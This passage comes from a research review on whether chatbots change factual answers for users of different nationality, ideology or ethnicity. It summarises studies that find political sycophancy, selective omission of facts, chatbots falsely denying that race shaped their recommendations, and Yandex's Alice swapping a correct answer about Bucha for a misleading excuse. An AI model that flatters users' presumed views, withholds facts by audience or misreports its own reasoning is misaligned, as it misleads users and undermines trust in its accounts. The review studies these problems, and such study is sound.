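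*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it varies politics and other personal facts within one experiment. It tested eight models, including recent ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with 2,700 invented users who differed in ideology, race, gender, age and education. The questions came from election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia and covered topics such as immigration and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

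On a five-point scale, the answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Ideology accounted for 10% to 37% of the variation in a model's answers after allowing for the other traits, none of which accounted for more than 2%. The experiment didn't vary nationality, but it shows that a user's political views can affect a model's answers much more than the user's other traits do. A model can roughly infer what a user thinks about immigration from "I'm a conservative", but it can't infer what a law student thinks about bombing apartment buildings from "I'm from Russia".

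### When the group outweighs the person

Models can still assume a lot about a user from a label if the label is political enough. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news reports and asked for their opinions. Some prompts said the user belonged to one of nine American voter groups, some included the user's argument for one side, and some did both. Three judge models scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

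All 13 models moved toward the presumed position of the user's group, even when the user hadn't expressed a view. The models most affected by a group description were often among the least affected by a stated opinion. Given only the user's group, Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points between its rightward and leftward shifts. Given only the user's opinion, it moved slightly in the opposite direction, so a test that used only stated opinions would make it look almost immune to sycophancy. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 4.6 points for groups and 10.3 for opinions.

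Some models shifted their answers toward the views of the user's group even when the user disagreed with those views. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, GPT-OSS-120B's answer moved 6.8 points to the right. The same model had an index of only 0.05 for nationality in *Poli-Bias*. The tasks were different, but the results suggest that a model can rely heavily on a political label and hardly at all on nationality. If a model did treat nationality like a political label, a Russian who opposed the war in Ukraine could get answers written for someone who supported it.

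Fu and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a stated identity affects which facts a user reads, as well as which opinions. When the model had no information about the user, language-model judges flagged 9% of its answers for leaving out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. The share rose to 20% when the model was given the user's group and 28% when it was given the user's opinion. A user may not notice the omissions if the tone is balanced. The figures depend on the judges identifying omissions correctly, though, and the prompts asked for opinion pieces, which are often selective.

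### Contested history

Researchers do not appear to have published a test in which a user states a nationality and then asks about genocide recognition, sovereignty or another dispute over national history. This is a serious gap, because people most expect a chatbot to flatter a user's country on these subjects.

The closest experiments assign a nationality to the model instead of the user. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, along with two countries' accounts of each, and asked whether one, both or neither account was correct. For disputes between China and the United States, the models chose the Chinese account 14% to 24% of the time. When the researchers added "You are a Chinese patriot" and told the models to answer from the Chinese perspective, they chose it 93% to 100% of the time.

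The models were following instructions, so this isn't sycophancy. The result shows that they can recognise China's version of events and endorse it on request, but not whether they would do so for a user who merely mentions being Chinese. The same limit applies to Li and colleagues' territorial questions, in which GPT-4 had to begin its answer with "As a citizen of" followed by the name of a country that claims the territory.

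*Echoes of Power* (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek "Who caused the Armenian genocide?", and both named the Ottoman Empire. Turkey's government rejects the term "genocide", so this question would suit a direct test of whether stating a nationality changes the answer. A researcher could easily repeat it with "I'm from Turkey" or "I'm from Armenia" in front and check whether the models still use the word and name the Ottoman Empire.

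*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) pairs documented accounts of events with revisionist ones, so it could supply many more such questions. One entry covers China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam, which official Chinese accounts call a "self-defensive counterattack". The radio question would also work. Guey and colleagues asked it in twelve languages but never told a model that the user was Russian.

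## What happens when identity is only implied by how the user writes

Most people don't say they are Russian or Italian before asking a chatbot who invented the radio. The model can infer their identity only from their writing, including the subjects they bring up, their word choice and their mistakes. These cues can change factual answers, but the average differences between ethnic groups or regions of birth are very small. Models also often don't use what they could infer about the user.

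### Real conversations before factual questions

Kearney and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, using the set-up described earlier, in which a real chat precedes each factual question. The people who wrote the chats had reported their ethnicity and region of birth. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, American government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. The researchers designed the questions so that the right answer wouldn't depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked this for the medical symptoms.

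Except for salaries, every question called for a yes or a no. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to give each word and calculated

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 72% and "No" a probability of 24%, the result is 72/96, or 75%. This method detects shifts too small to change the answer a user reads.

The researchers then measured sensitivity and bias. *Sensitivity* is the share of questions on which a group's results differ significantly from a reference group's. For ethnicity, the reference group was White users. *Bias* is a consistent difference in one direction across all the questions on a subject. To measure bias on politically charged facts, the researchers labeled each possible answer as liberal or conservative in American terms.

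A model can be very sensitive without being biased. Suppose its answers to Asian users are more liberal on ten questions and more conservative by the same amount on ten others. All twenty questions count toward sensitivity, but the bias is zero because the shifts cancel out.

Neither measure records whether an answer is correct. Answering "yes" to the question about extreme weather counts as liberal, and the scientific evidence also supports that answer. On other questions, the conservative answer may be accurate. A shift in either direction therefore doesn't by itself show that a group received more false information.

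### Ethnicity and region of birth

Both models' answers differed significantly between Black and White users on more than half of the questions in some subjects. Answers also differed significantly by region of birth on at least half of the questions in some subjects. Chance alone would produce a significant result on about 5% of questions. The medical and legal figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose the questions on which each model was least certain.

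On politically charged facts, Llama 3 and Qwen3 both gave more liberal answers to Hispanic users and more conservative answers to Black users than they gave to White users. Qwen3 was much more sensitive to identity on these questions, but the two models' biases tended to run in the same direction (a correlation of 0.81). On legal questions, their biases tended to run in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.52), so a bias in one model doesn't reliably predict the same bias in another.

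Both models also recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White ones. The largest gap between any two groups was just over $400.

The results for Black users may be results for African users, since the vast majority of Black people in the data were from Africa and vice versa. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two, and their comparison of ethnic groups doesn't adjust for region of birth. This affects how to interpret the political result, because most Black Americans vote Democratic, and a model that stereotyped these users as Black Americans would probably have given them more liberal answers.

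### How a significant difference can be tiny

A statistically significant difference is one that chance would rarely produce, but it can still be too small to matter. Suppose a model's probability of answering "Yes" averages 60% after chats by one group and 61% after chats by another. Suppose also that it typically varies by 10 percentage points from chat to chat. With 4,000 independent chats in each group, the standard error, which measures how much the gap between the averages would vary by chance, is

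10 × √(1/4,000 + 1/4,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

The 1-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors, and the usual threshold for significance is about two. With only 50 chats per group, the standard error would be 2 points and the same gap would not be significant.

The gap matters equally little to users in both cases. If the model picks its answer according to the probabilities, one more person in a hundred gets a "Yes". If it always gives the more likely word, the gap changes the answer only after chats that leave the model very close to 50%. That is about two in a hundred chats if the probabilities follow a bell curve.

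Kearney and colleagues found similarly small biases on politically charged facts. Their coefficients for ethnicity and gender are roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, the scale their statistical model uses. A coefficient of 0.1 would raise the probability of a liberal answer from 50% to 52.5%, or from 90% to 90.9%.

Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of the experiment in 2026 and reported the size of the differences. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, chose 50 questions on each subject and recorded the models' actual answers. They added a second collection of 26,521 English chats, about half from people in India and half from people in the United States.

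Groups differed significantly in 108 of the 240 comparisons across models, subjects and personal attributes. But on the yes/no questions, the significant gaps between the most distinct groups averaged fewer than 1.5 answers out of 50 and never exceeded 2.5. Significant salary gaps averaged $360, with a maximum of $571, which is close to what Kearney and colleagues found. The answers differed most by region of birth, region of residence, religion and ethnicity.

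The gap was even smaller on politically charged facts. It averaged 0.73 percentage points for Llama and Qwen, with the same chats as the original study.

However, Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged the answers over each set of 50 questions, so a liberal shift on one question could cancel a conservative shift on another. The number of questions with a noticeable difference could therefore be higher than 2.5.

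Real conversations produce detectable differences between groups, and some of these differences run consistently in one direction. This is weaker than Kearney and colleagues' warning that models could "create different political factual realities for people of different identities", and it doesn't show that an African user and a European user typically get different facts. The questions concerned American politics and services, so the effect could be larger for disputes over national history.

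### What the user was talking about

In tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, answers varied far more between individual conversations than between groups. Salary recommendations differed by up to $20,000 from one conversation to another, and average answers to yes/no questions differed by up to 50 percentage points.

To see what might explain this, the researchers compared pairs of users who belonged to the same or different groups and had discussed the same or different topics. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in each pair.

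| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic got recommendations almost $1,500 apart. Discussing different topics added $173 to $184 to that gap, while being from different groups added only $3 to $14. Most of the variation must therefore come from something more specific than the broad topic, such as the details of the chat or its wording.

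Some links between topic and advice are intuitive. Models recommended higher salaries to users who had been discussing luxury travel and lower ones to users who had mentioned a tight budget. Other links are harder to explain. Models gave more conservative answers to political questions after conversations about pets, and more liberal ones after discussions of the novel *1984*.

The topics users discuss can produce differences between groups even if the model infers nothing about the user. Users in Europe and the Americas talked about animals and pets more than users elsewhere. Models were more likely to tell users who had discussed pets to see a doctor, and users in Europe and the Americas got this advice more often.

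The second collection of chats gives some support to this explanation. Its organisers supplied the opening prompt for about three-quarters of the conversations, so users had less freedom to choose topics than in the original chats. For the attributes recorded in both collections, 28% of comparisons in the second showed significant differences between groups, compared with 48% in the original.

But topic seems to explain only part of the difference between groups. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical analysis, the influence of users' personal attributes fell by only about 14%. This may be an underestimate, because it averages over both collections, including conversations whose topics the organisers supplied. Those topics can't reflect a user's background the way a topic the user chose can. The rest of the difference could come from wording, details within a topic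 or the model inferring who the user is.

### Varieties of English

A question written in Indian English can hint at the user's nationality without any change of topic. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (October 2025), Pan, Choi and colleagues used software to rewrite factual test questions in six varieties of English, changing only the grammar of the questions and leaving the answer options alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two varieties associated with countries other than the United States.

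| Test and model | Standard American | Indian | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions from Google users, Mistral 7B | 85.4 | 81.2 | 79.8 |
| Yes/no questions from Google users, GPT-4o mini | 87.7 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| Science exam questions, GPT-4o mini | 97.7 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| Exam questions on 57 subjects, GPT-4o mini | 71.5 | 68.8 | 68.7 |

The researchers also report much larger drops, of up to about 20 percentage points, among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. These drops do not measure the change in overall accuracy. On the exam with 57 subjects, the small model Gemma 2B lost 21.6% of its previously correct answers when the questions were in Singaporean English, but its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so many of its original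 correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

Pan and colleagues attribute the real losses in accuracy to trouble parsing certain grammar. Much of the loss came from three features: using "it" where standard English has "there", leaving out "is" or "are", and saying "y'all". Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, even though it is a common sign of a non-native writer. If the models had been giving worse answers because a user seemed foreign, a missing "the" should have mattered more.

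*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers rather than using software to imitate them, which may not reproduce how people really write. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. The other four models also had gaps of about one percentage point or less. Most of the writers had advanced English, so people who struggle with the language might see a larger gap.

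Telling a model whether the writer was a native speaker sometimes affected its answers much more than the writing itself did. The researchers instructed each model to respond as if it were talking to a native or a non-native speaker, and sometimes gave the wrong label. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy was about 87% for writers labeled native and 63% for writers labeled non-native, whether or not the label was correct. Some of its failures were answers in Spanish, French or Indonesian, so the drop doesn't mean that Claude gave non-native speakers false facts. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed.

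All of these models are now old. The experiments also measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so they can't show whether a question in Indian English makes a model more likely to credit Jagadish Chandra Bose with inventing the radio.

### Inferring an identity without acting on it

A model may be able to infer where a user lives but not use that information in its answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tests for this with invented conversations for users in ten countries. In one, a user mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac, then asks for the temperature shown in a picture. The researchers checked whether the model could name the user's country when asked and, separately, whether it answered in the units used there.

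The best model from each of four families named the right country about 80% of the time with one cue and almost always with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as cues were added, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user. Telling models to infer the user's background before answering made their choice of units about as accurate as their choice of country, or more accurate.

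The researchers conclude that models can infer a user's culture but don't connect it to what they know about local units. However, the models may not have inferred the country until someone asked. Models may adapt more when they reason before replying, since ordinary step-by-step reasoning also improved their choice of units, even without an instruction to consider the user's background.

Informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in 2026 found a similar gap with social class. The tester invented one user who talked about Aspen and boarding school and another who worked double shifts and had trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary, and the tester then asked each model to estimate each user's current income.

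Gemini estimated the first user's income at about $800,000 to $1 million, roughly ten times its $85,000 estimate for the second. But the salaries it had recommended for them, about $147,500 and $145,000, differed by less than 2%. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT declined to estimate an income but cited Aspen and boarding school as clues.

Book and travel suggestions, however, varied with how the user wrote. Cheerful messages with an emoji were more likely to get romance novels, and blunt ones science fiction and thrillers. Travel advice focused more on safety and wellness for users who seemed female, and more on surfing and nightlife for users who seemed male.

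The tester suggests that training has taught these models to use such inferences for matters of taste but not where doing so would look like discrimination. That is plausible, but the samples were small and the tests focused on class and gender, not nationality. The emoji may also have indicated that the user wanted a lighthearted book without indicating that the user was a woman. The later question about income may have prompted Gemini's estimates.

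A more controlled experiment also found that implied identity affects recommendations. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that were identical except for identity cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American celebration. They asked five small open models to recommend films. Cues suggesting a Black user changed the recommendations of all five models. Cues suggesting a White user had no significant effect on any of them, possibly because the models' default recommendations already resembled those they would give a White user.

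The researchers also compared the models' activations after each pair of conversations, and larger differences usually came with larger changes in the recommendations. Removing the direction associated with a cue could suppress its effect, so the models were using the information in that direction. That information may have been an association with Kwanzaa, though, rather than a belief about the user's race. Yan and colleagues didn't test factual questions.

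### ChatGPT and inferred political views

Political opinions can suggest a wider outlook even when the user never names a party. In November 2025, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs that are typical of either Republican or Democratic voters (*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, 2025). They entered the opinions through ChatGPT's memory feature or custom instructions, a setting where users can describe themselves. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored opinions.

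The stored opinions affected answers on other subjects. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT gave the user whose custom instructions expressed Republican views the suggestion of finishing border barriers, and it suggested clean energy to the one with Democratic views. Across the questions, words such as "economy" and "local" were more common in answers to the Republican users, and "democracy" and "global" were more common in answers to the Democratic users.

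Most of these changes are in advice and emphasis, and the researchers deliberately avoided questions with only one correct answer. But a few involve facts that ChatGPT gave to some users and left out for others. When it explained whether voter registration should be necessary, it mentioned problems with the current system to both Democratic users but to neither Republican user. Its answers about the effects of climate change were broadly the same for everyone.

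The sample is too small to show how reliable these differences are. ChatGPT's selection of news stories changed greatly when the researchers asked the same account again on another day. They asked the other six questions only once per account and setting, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the stored opinions rather than normal variation between answers. They also didn't check the answers for accuracy.

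The small differences that Kearney et al. and Neplenbroek et al. found after single conversations may be larger for long-term users. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that long-term conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views, possibly making it less accurate.

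## Whether this is personalization, bias or deception

A chatbot that names Popov to one user and leaves him out for another could be personalizing its answers, showing a bias, deceiving someone, or doing more than one of these at once. *Personalization* means fitting an answer to the person who asked. *Bias* means consistently favoring or disfavoring some group or claim, whatever the cause. Most definitions of *deception* also depend on what the speaker believes and intends, so it is harder to establish from answers alone.

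### Lying, deceiving and misleading

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying with four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false, and nobody has to believe it. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He lies even though the comrade turns out to be there.

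Deception, by contrast, has to succeed. On the traditional definition, you deceive people when you intentionally cause them to believe something that is false and that you know or believe to be false. You can do this without saying anything untrue. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this *paltering*. A chatbot's answer can mislead in the same way if its selection of true facts leaves a false impression.

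Some philosophers think the traditional definition of deception is too strict because it requires the deceiver to believe the claim is false. Suppose Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and the bridge is dangerous. Michael seems to have deceived her, although he didn't believe his claim was false. Thomas Carson's definition covers this case by requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. This definition suits language models better, since a model may have no settled view of a question.

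Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who choose words for their effect and don't care whether what they say is true.

In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others while pursuing some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the deceiver to have any particular mental state, so researchers can apply it without deciding whether a model has beliefs.

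| Term | Speaker's belief | Speaker's intention | Effect on the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The statement is false | The listener will believe it | None required |
| Deceiving, traditional definition | The claim is false | The listener will believe the claim | A false belief |
| Deceiving, Carson's definition | Does not believe the claim is true | The listener will believe the claim | A false belief |
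| Misleading by selection (paltering) | The statement is true but implies something false | The listener will believe what it implies | None required |
| Bullshit | No concern for whether the statement is true | To make an impression or serve another purpose | None required |
| AI deception, as Park and colleagues define it | None required | None required, but the behaviour must serve some outcome other than the truth | False beliefs, as a regular pattern |

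Philosophers disagree about whether withholding information counts as deception. If you hide part of a newspaper so that someone won't learn about an earthquake, some say you have deceived that person. Others, including James Mahon in his encyclopedia entry, argue that you have only kept the person ignorant, which is different from causing a false belief.

People disagree about whether a language model can believe or intend anything. A researcher can still treat a model as believing a claim if its activations represent the claim as true and that representation affects what it writes. Intention is harder to define for a model, but the closest equivalent may be that training favoured an answer because of what it led users to believe, for example if human raters rewarded flattering accounts of their own countries.

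People can deceive each other through machines. The encyclopedia's example is someone who lies to a bank by typing false answers into a cash machine. Similarly, a company could deceive its users through a chatbot that has no intentions of its own, because the people who build the chatbot have beliefs and intentions in the ordinary sense.

### The case for tailoring

People often adapt factual answers to their listeners, for instance by choosing familiar units. A teacher in St Petersburg may introduce radio through Popov because the pupils already know his name. A speaker can reasonably choose what to include based on what the listener knows. Guey and colleagues accept that a locally relevant answer isn't harmful in itself.

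Giving everyone the same answer wouldn't necessarily be neutral either. Answers in other languages leave Popov out about half the time. If a developer made the Russian answers match them, the only change would be that Russian users would hear about him less often.

Critics can reply that tailoring justifies changing the presentation but not the content. Converting a temperature to another unit doesn't change it, but leaving Popov out of an account of radio removes information. If his demonstration is relevant to the question, it is relevant for an Italian user too. This argument is persuasive for long answers, which have room for all the main claimants. But a one-sentence answer has to leave someone out, and defenders of tailoring can fairly ask why it should always be the same person.

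### The case against tailoring

Users usually can't tell that someone else would have received a different answer. Guey and colleagues compare language models to the monuments and holidays that countries use to commemorate their inventors, but point out that a chatbot doesn't show whose version of history it gives. Readers of a Russian schoolbook can see who published it and allow for its point of view, whereas a chatbot looks equally authoritative in every language.

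Users also can't easily correct a model's wrong guess about their background. In experiments with synthetic conversations, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models inferred users' backgrounds from stereotypical cues. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity. A user who corrected the mistake might therefore still get answers tailored to the wrong background.

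Tailoring can also leave people without a common set of facts to argue from. Guey and colleagues give the example of a class in Lisbon that asks in Portuguese who invented the airplane and hears about Santos-Dumont, while the same lesson in English may not mention him. Famous English-speaking claimants appear in answers in every language, so people who ask only in English are the least likely to learn that other countries have claimants too.

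The best reply is that people never had a common set of facts. The Soviet Union promoted Popov as the inventor of radio with an official campaign and an annual holiday. Most chatbot answers treat the inventor as disputed, which may be more balanced than what many people learned at school. Users can also ask a follow-up question. When a question named two candidates, the answers included a given candidate 84% to 91% of the time.

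But users have to have heard of Popov to ask about him by name, so follow-up questions are least useful to people who lack the most information. Chatbots could still be better than national schoolbooks, and no one has measured whether they make people's accounts of history more alike or more different.

### Three moral tests

Jin and colleagues argue that implicit personalization is neither good nor bad in itself. They propose judging each use of it with questions from three schools of moral philosophy.

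Consequentialists would judge a tailored answer by whether it does more good than the untailored one, which depends on whose good counts and over what period. Jin and colleagues distinguish a user's satisfaction from the actual benefit to that user, and they include effects on other people and on society.

Deontologists judge an action by duties and rules. To apply this view, Jin and colleagues ask whether using someone's background breaks a law, such as a ban on discrimination, whether the system stores the information, and who else could use it later. Contractualists look for rules that people could agree to. They would ask whether the public would accept the practice after discussing it, and whether users know about it and have consented.

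The researchers judge that a model helps the user when it tells an American that a football is brown, but harms students when it writes worse essays for those who use African American English or learned English as a second language. They give a mixed verdict on a third case, in which a model reinforces misinformation. In that experiment, a user might claim that the earth is flat and then ask whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered 88.7% of such questions correctly for users who had stated a true belief, and about 7 percentage points fewer for users who had stated a false one.

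Jin and colleagues call this case mixed because a wrong answer may please the user while harming society. That seems to understate the harm to the user, since a parent who gets a false answer about vaccines may suffer for it too.

The tests give different results for disputed history. Mentioning Popov to a Russian probably passes the consequentialist test if the answer also mentions Marconi. It does less well on the contractualist test, because users generally don't know that the language affects the answer. The legal test is weak because governments write the laws, so a chatbot that repeated a government's propaganda could pass by obeying a censorship law. Many deontologists would instead ask whether the developer has a duty not to mislead people, whatever the law requires.

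### Why bias and personalization are hard to tell apart

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked seven chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods to invented American users. Some users stated their race, for example "keep in mind, I am Black". Others mentioned something associated with a racial group, wrote in a dialect or gave no cue. The researchers used government statistics to calculate the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places.

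Stating a race changed the recommendations most. Mentioning something associated with a group had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect had a minimal effect that was only occasionally significant.

The recommendation alone isn't enough to tell whether the model has helped the user or stereotyped them. A Black student may want to attend a historically Black university, and a model that doesn't account for this gives worse advice. Another student may only have mentioned volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities, without wanting race to affect the list. Both could receive the same recommendations. Whether these are helpful or stereotyped depends on what each student wanted, and the model often doesn't have that information.

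Ignoring race doesn't solve the problem, because when users gave no cue about their race, the recommendations closely resembled those for White users. White users could therefore get much the same results without mentioning their race, while others had to reveal more about themselves to get an answer that suited them. Kantharuban and colleagues describe both using race and ignoring it as imperfect options, and they argue that users should at least know when their identity has affected an answer.

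When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots sometimes answered that it hadn't, even though the recommendations had shifted. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

| Model | No cue about race | Cue given, influence denied | Cue given, influence acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
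| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |

The shifts were much smaller when the models denied an influence, so the denials weren't random. When GPT-4o mini denied an influence, its university recommendations for Black users barely shifted (11.18%, compared with 11.17% without a cue).

A chatbot's false denial that race affected its answer may be an error rather than a lie, because a model's explanation of its own answers can be wrong. Either way, asking the chatbot doesn't tell the user whether race played a part.

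Kantharuban and colleagues want users to know when a system has inferred their identity and to control how the system uses it. This works well for recommendations, because the best university depends partly on what the student wants, but less well for facts. A chatbot could reasonably explain that it began with Popov because the question was in Russian. But disclosing that an answer was tailored to Russian speakers wouldn't make it acceptable for the chatbot to claim that the Bucha massacre was staged.

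### Popov in Russian answers

The extra mentions of Popov in Russian are a language effect, and Guey and colleagues didn't test whether implicit personalization plays any part. Mentioning him isn't a lie, because he has a serious claim.

The answers that leave him out are more open to criticism. Someone who reads only about Marconi and Tesla may conclude that Russia has no candidate. But nothing suggests that anyone designed the models to create that impression. The encyclopedia describes a very broad definition of deception that includes unintentionally letting someone remain ignorant. That definition is of little use here, because it would also make every incomplete encyclopedia entry deceptive.

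"Bias" fits better, because the omissions mostly affect claimants who are little known outside their own countries. A developer can object to that pattern and try to change it without accusing the model of dishonesty.

### DeepSeek's wording in Russian

DeepSeek's use of "denazification" for the invasion of Ukraine in its Russian answers is more serious, because the word misleads readers who accept it. It still isn't clear that this was deception, since DeepSeek's accurate answers in English don't show what the model represented as true while writing in Russian.

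In an example from the encyclopedia, Andrew gets Ben to read a book that argues for the existence of vampires in England, and Ben believes it. On Mahon's definition, Andrew hasn't deceived Ben unless he wrote the book to fool him. The Russian officials who introduced the term "denazification" are like the author of the book. DeepSeek is somewhere in between, because it writes its own sentences but may only be reproducing a pattern in Russian texts.

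If a model gives the usual Russian phrase in Russian and the usual English phrase in English without checking either against the evidence, it is indifferent to the truth, which fits Frankfurt's idea of bullshit well. The comparison isn't exact, because Frankfurt's bullshitter is trying to make an impression and a model may not be trying to do anything. Developers also train models to be accurate, so the indifference is a matter of degree.

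The developer's choices could also play a part. StopFake describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered a question about Bucha with only a vague acknowledgment of international concern, then added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". This looks more like an official Chinese position than a habit picked up from Russian texts. If someone trained the model to change the subject like this, the answer could be paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The wording alone doesn't show whether anyone did.

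### Alice's overwritten answer

Alice is the strongest case for deception, although the deceiver would be a company rather than a model. Res Publica quotes Alice's first answer in English as "there is no convincing evidence that Ukraine organized mass killings in Bucha". The replacement read, "There are topics where I might be wrong. It's better to keep quiet."

Removing the first answer only withholds information, which on Mahon's view is not deception. The replacement also gives a reason, suggesting that Alice was unsure of the facts. But the deleted answer was correct, and the system seems to have hidden it because of the subject. A user who believed the explanation would have a false belief about why Alice refused, even if not about Bucha.

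Yandex had another reason to avoid the question. The Moscow Times (2024) reported in May that Alexander Kraynov, the company's head of AI development, had hinted that an answer the Kremlin considered "wrong" could lead to criminal prosecution. Protecting staff from prosecution is a different motive from wanting to mislead users, but someone who knowingly gives a false explanation to stay out of trouble still intends the listener to accept it.

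Some Russian officials objected to Alice's silence. Kraynov was responding to Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, who had complained that Alice refused to discuss Bucha while ChatGPT at least gave both sides. According to Res Publica, former president Dmitry Medvedev called Alice a "terrible coward" the same year. By the time of the audit published in January 2026, Alice was telling Russian speakers that the massacre was staged. Samokhodskyi reports that it also blamed Ukraine, backed by the West, for starting the war. The complaints may have contributed to this change, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they did.

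Many users may believe Alice's answers about the war, so saying that users know Russian products are censored on the subject is a weak defence. Samokhodskyi told Nilsson-Julien that Russian speakers in the European Union may use Yandex simply because it is familiar and works in their language. The defence could draw on the philosopher Jennifer Saul's suggestion that when a totalitarian state forces people to repeat claims that everyone knows are false, the claims may no longer be genuine lies.

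The false Russian answers would be deception by Yandex if its staff knew they were false and chose to have Alice give them. They could also come from Russian texts in the training data, without anyone having chosen them. The overwritten English answer doesn't show which happened, because a model can give a true account in one language and a false one in another.

### Softer legal answers

Both Qwen models in *Poli-Bias* softened their legal analysis for students from the attacking country. This would be sycophancy if the models assumed those students wanted to hear their country defended.

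Softening can mislead without any false statement. In another part of the study, Armenia and Azerbaijan swapped roles in a scenario where an army abducted about 3,500 children and forced them to fight. Mistral-Small-3.2 said both times that this violated international law, but it discussed genocide only when Azerbaijan was the attacker. A student who read only the answer with Armenia as the attacker wouldn't know that the other one discussed genocide. If the student's nationality had the same effect, Russian and Ukrainian students could get different accounts of the law for the same facts.

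Abboud and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their experiment can't show whether the softer answers were deceptive. For that, the Qwen models would have to represent the attack as more serious than they wrote. The second mention of "Russia" may instead have changed how the models weighed the arguments. Legal judgements also leave room for reasonable disagreement, so a milder answer isn't always false. "Sycophancy" is a fair label for the small average shift, but the evidence doesn't establish deception.

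### Maps that change with the viewer's country

Online maps have for years shown different borders to users in different countries. In 2020, The Washington Post reported that Google Maps showed Kashmir as fully under Indian control to users in India, while users elsewhere saw dotted lines marking a dispute. Google says its local versions follow local laws on names and borders.

Google's maps of Kashmir resemble GPT-4's answers about Crimea in that both give each side its own version. But Google's staff know that the border is disputed and choose what each country sees, so the case for intention is clearer than with most chatbot answers. A solid line around Kashmir also presents the border as settled, so a user in India may wrongly believe that it is.

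In other ways, the maps are easier to defend. Google varies them under a public policy, and anyone can check the differences by comparing two versions, with the same result each time. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so differences between countries are harder to check. Often nobody decided that the answers should differ by country, and the developer may not know that they do.

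The policy and the law don't help a user in India who has never heard of them. A short note on the map saying that other countries see a different border would help more. Russian users could also benefit from a note saying that answers about the radio vary by language, even if the model hasn't inferred anything about the user.

### What would show that a model deceives its users

Evidence for deception by the model itself, based on a user's identity, would need to establish three things.

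- The model represents the same fact as true for both users. Otherwise, each answer may match what the model represents at the time, and the difference may only show that its knowledge is inconsistent.
- It asserts incompatible things to them. Choosing different examples isn't enough, although a selection that strongly implies a falsehood could be.
- The difference depends on the model's representation of the user. If the language or a stray word produces the change directly, the model hasn't chosen its answer for a particular audience.

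Some experiments have established parts of this. The work on Llama 3.3 70B mentioned earlier found that the model's internal factual knowledge stayed stable when identity cues changed, even though its answers changed. This is relevant to the first two conditions but doesn't establish the third, because an identity cue can also affect an answer through ordinary word associations.

Chen and colleagues came closer to showing the third condition. When they steered a model's representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, the model stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii. But the steering may also have changed the model's representation of flights. *Reading Between the Prompts* likewise shows that researchers can read and shift a model's representation of the user, but it doesn't show that the model represents one claim as true and states another.

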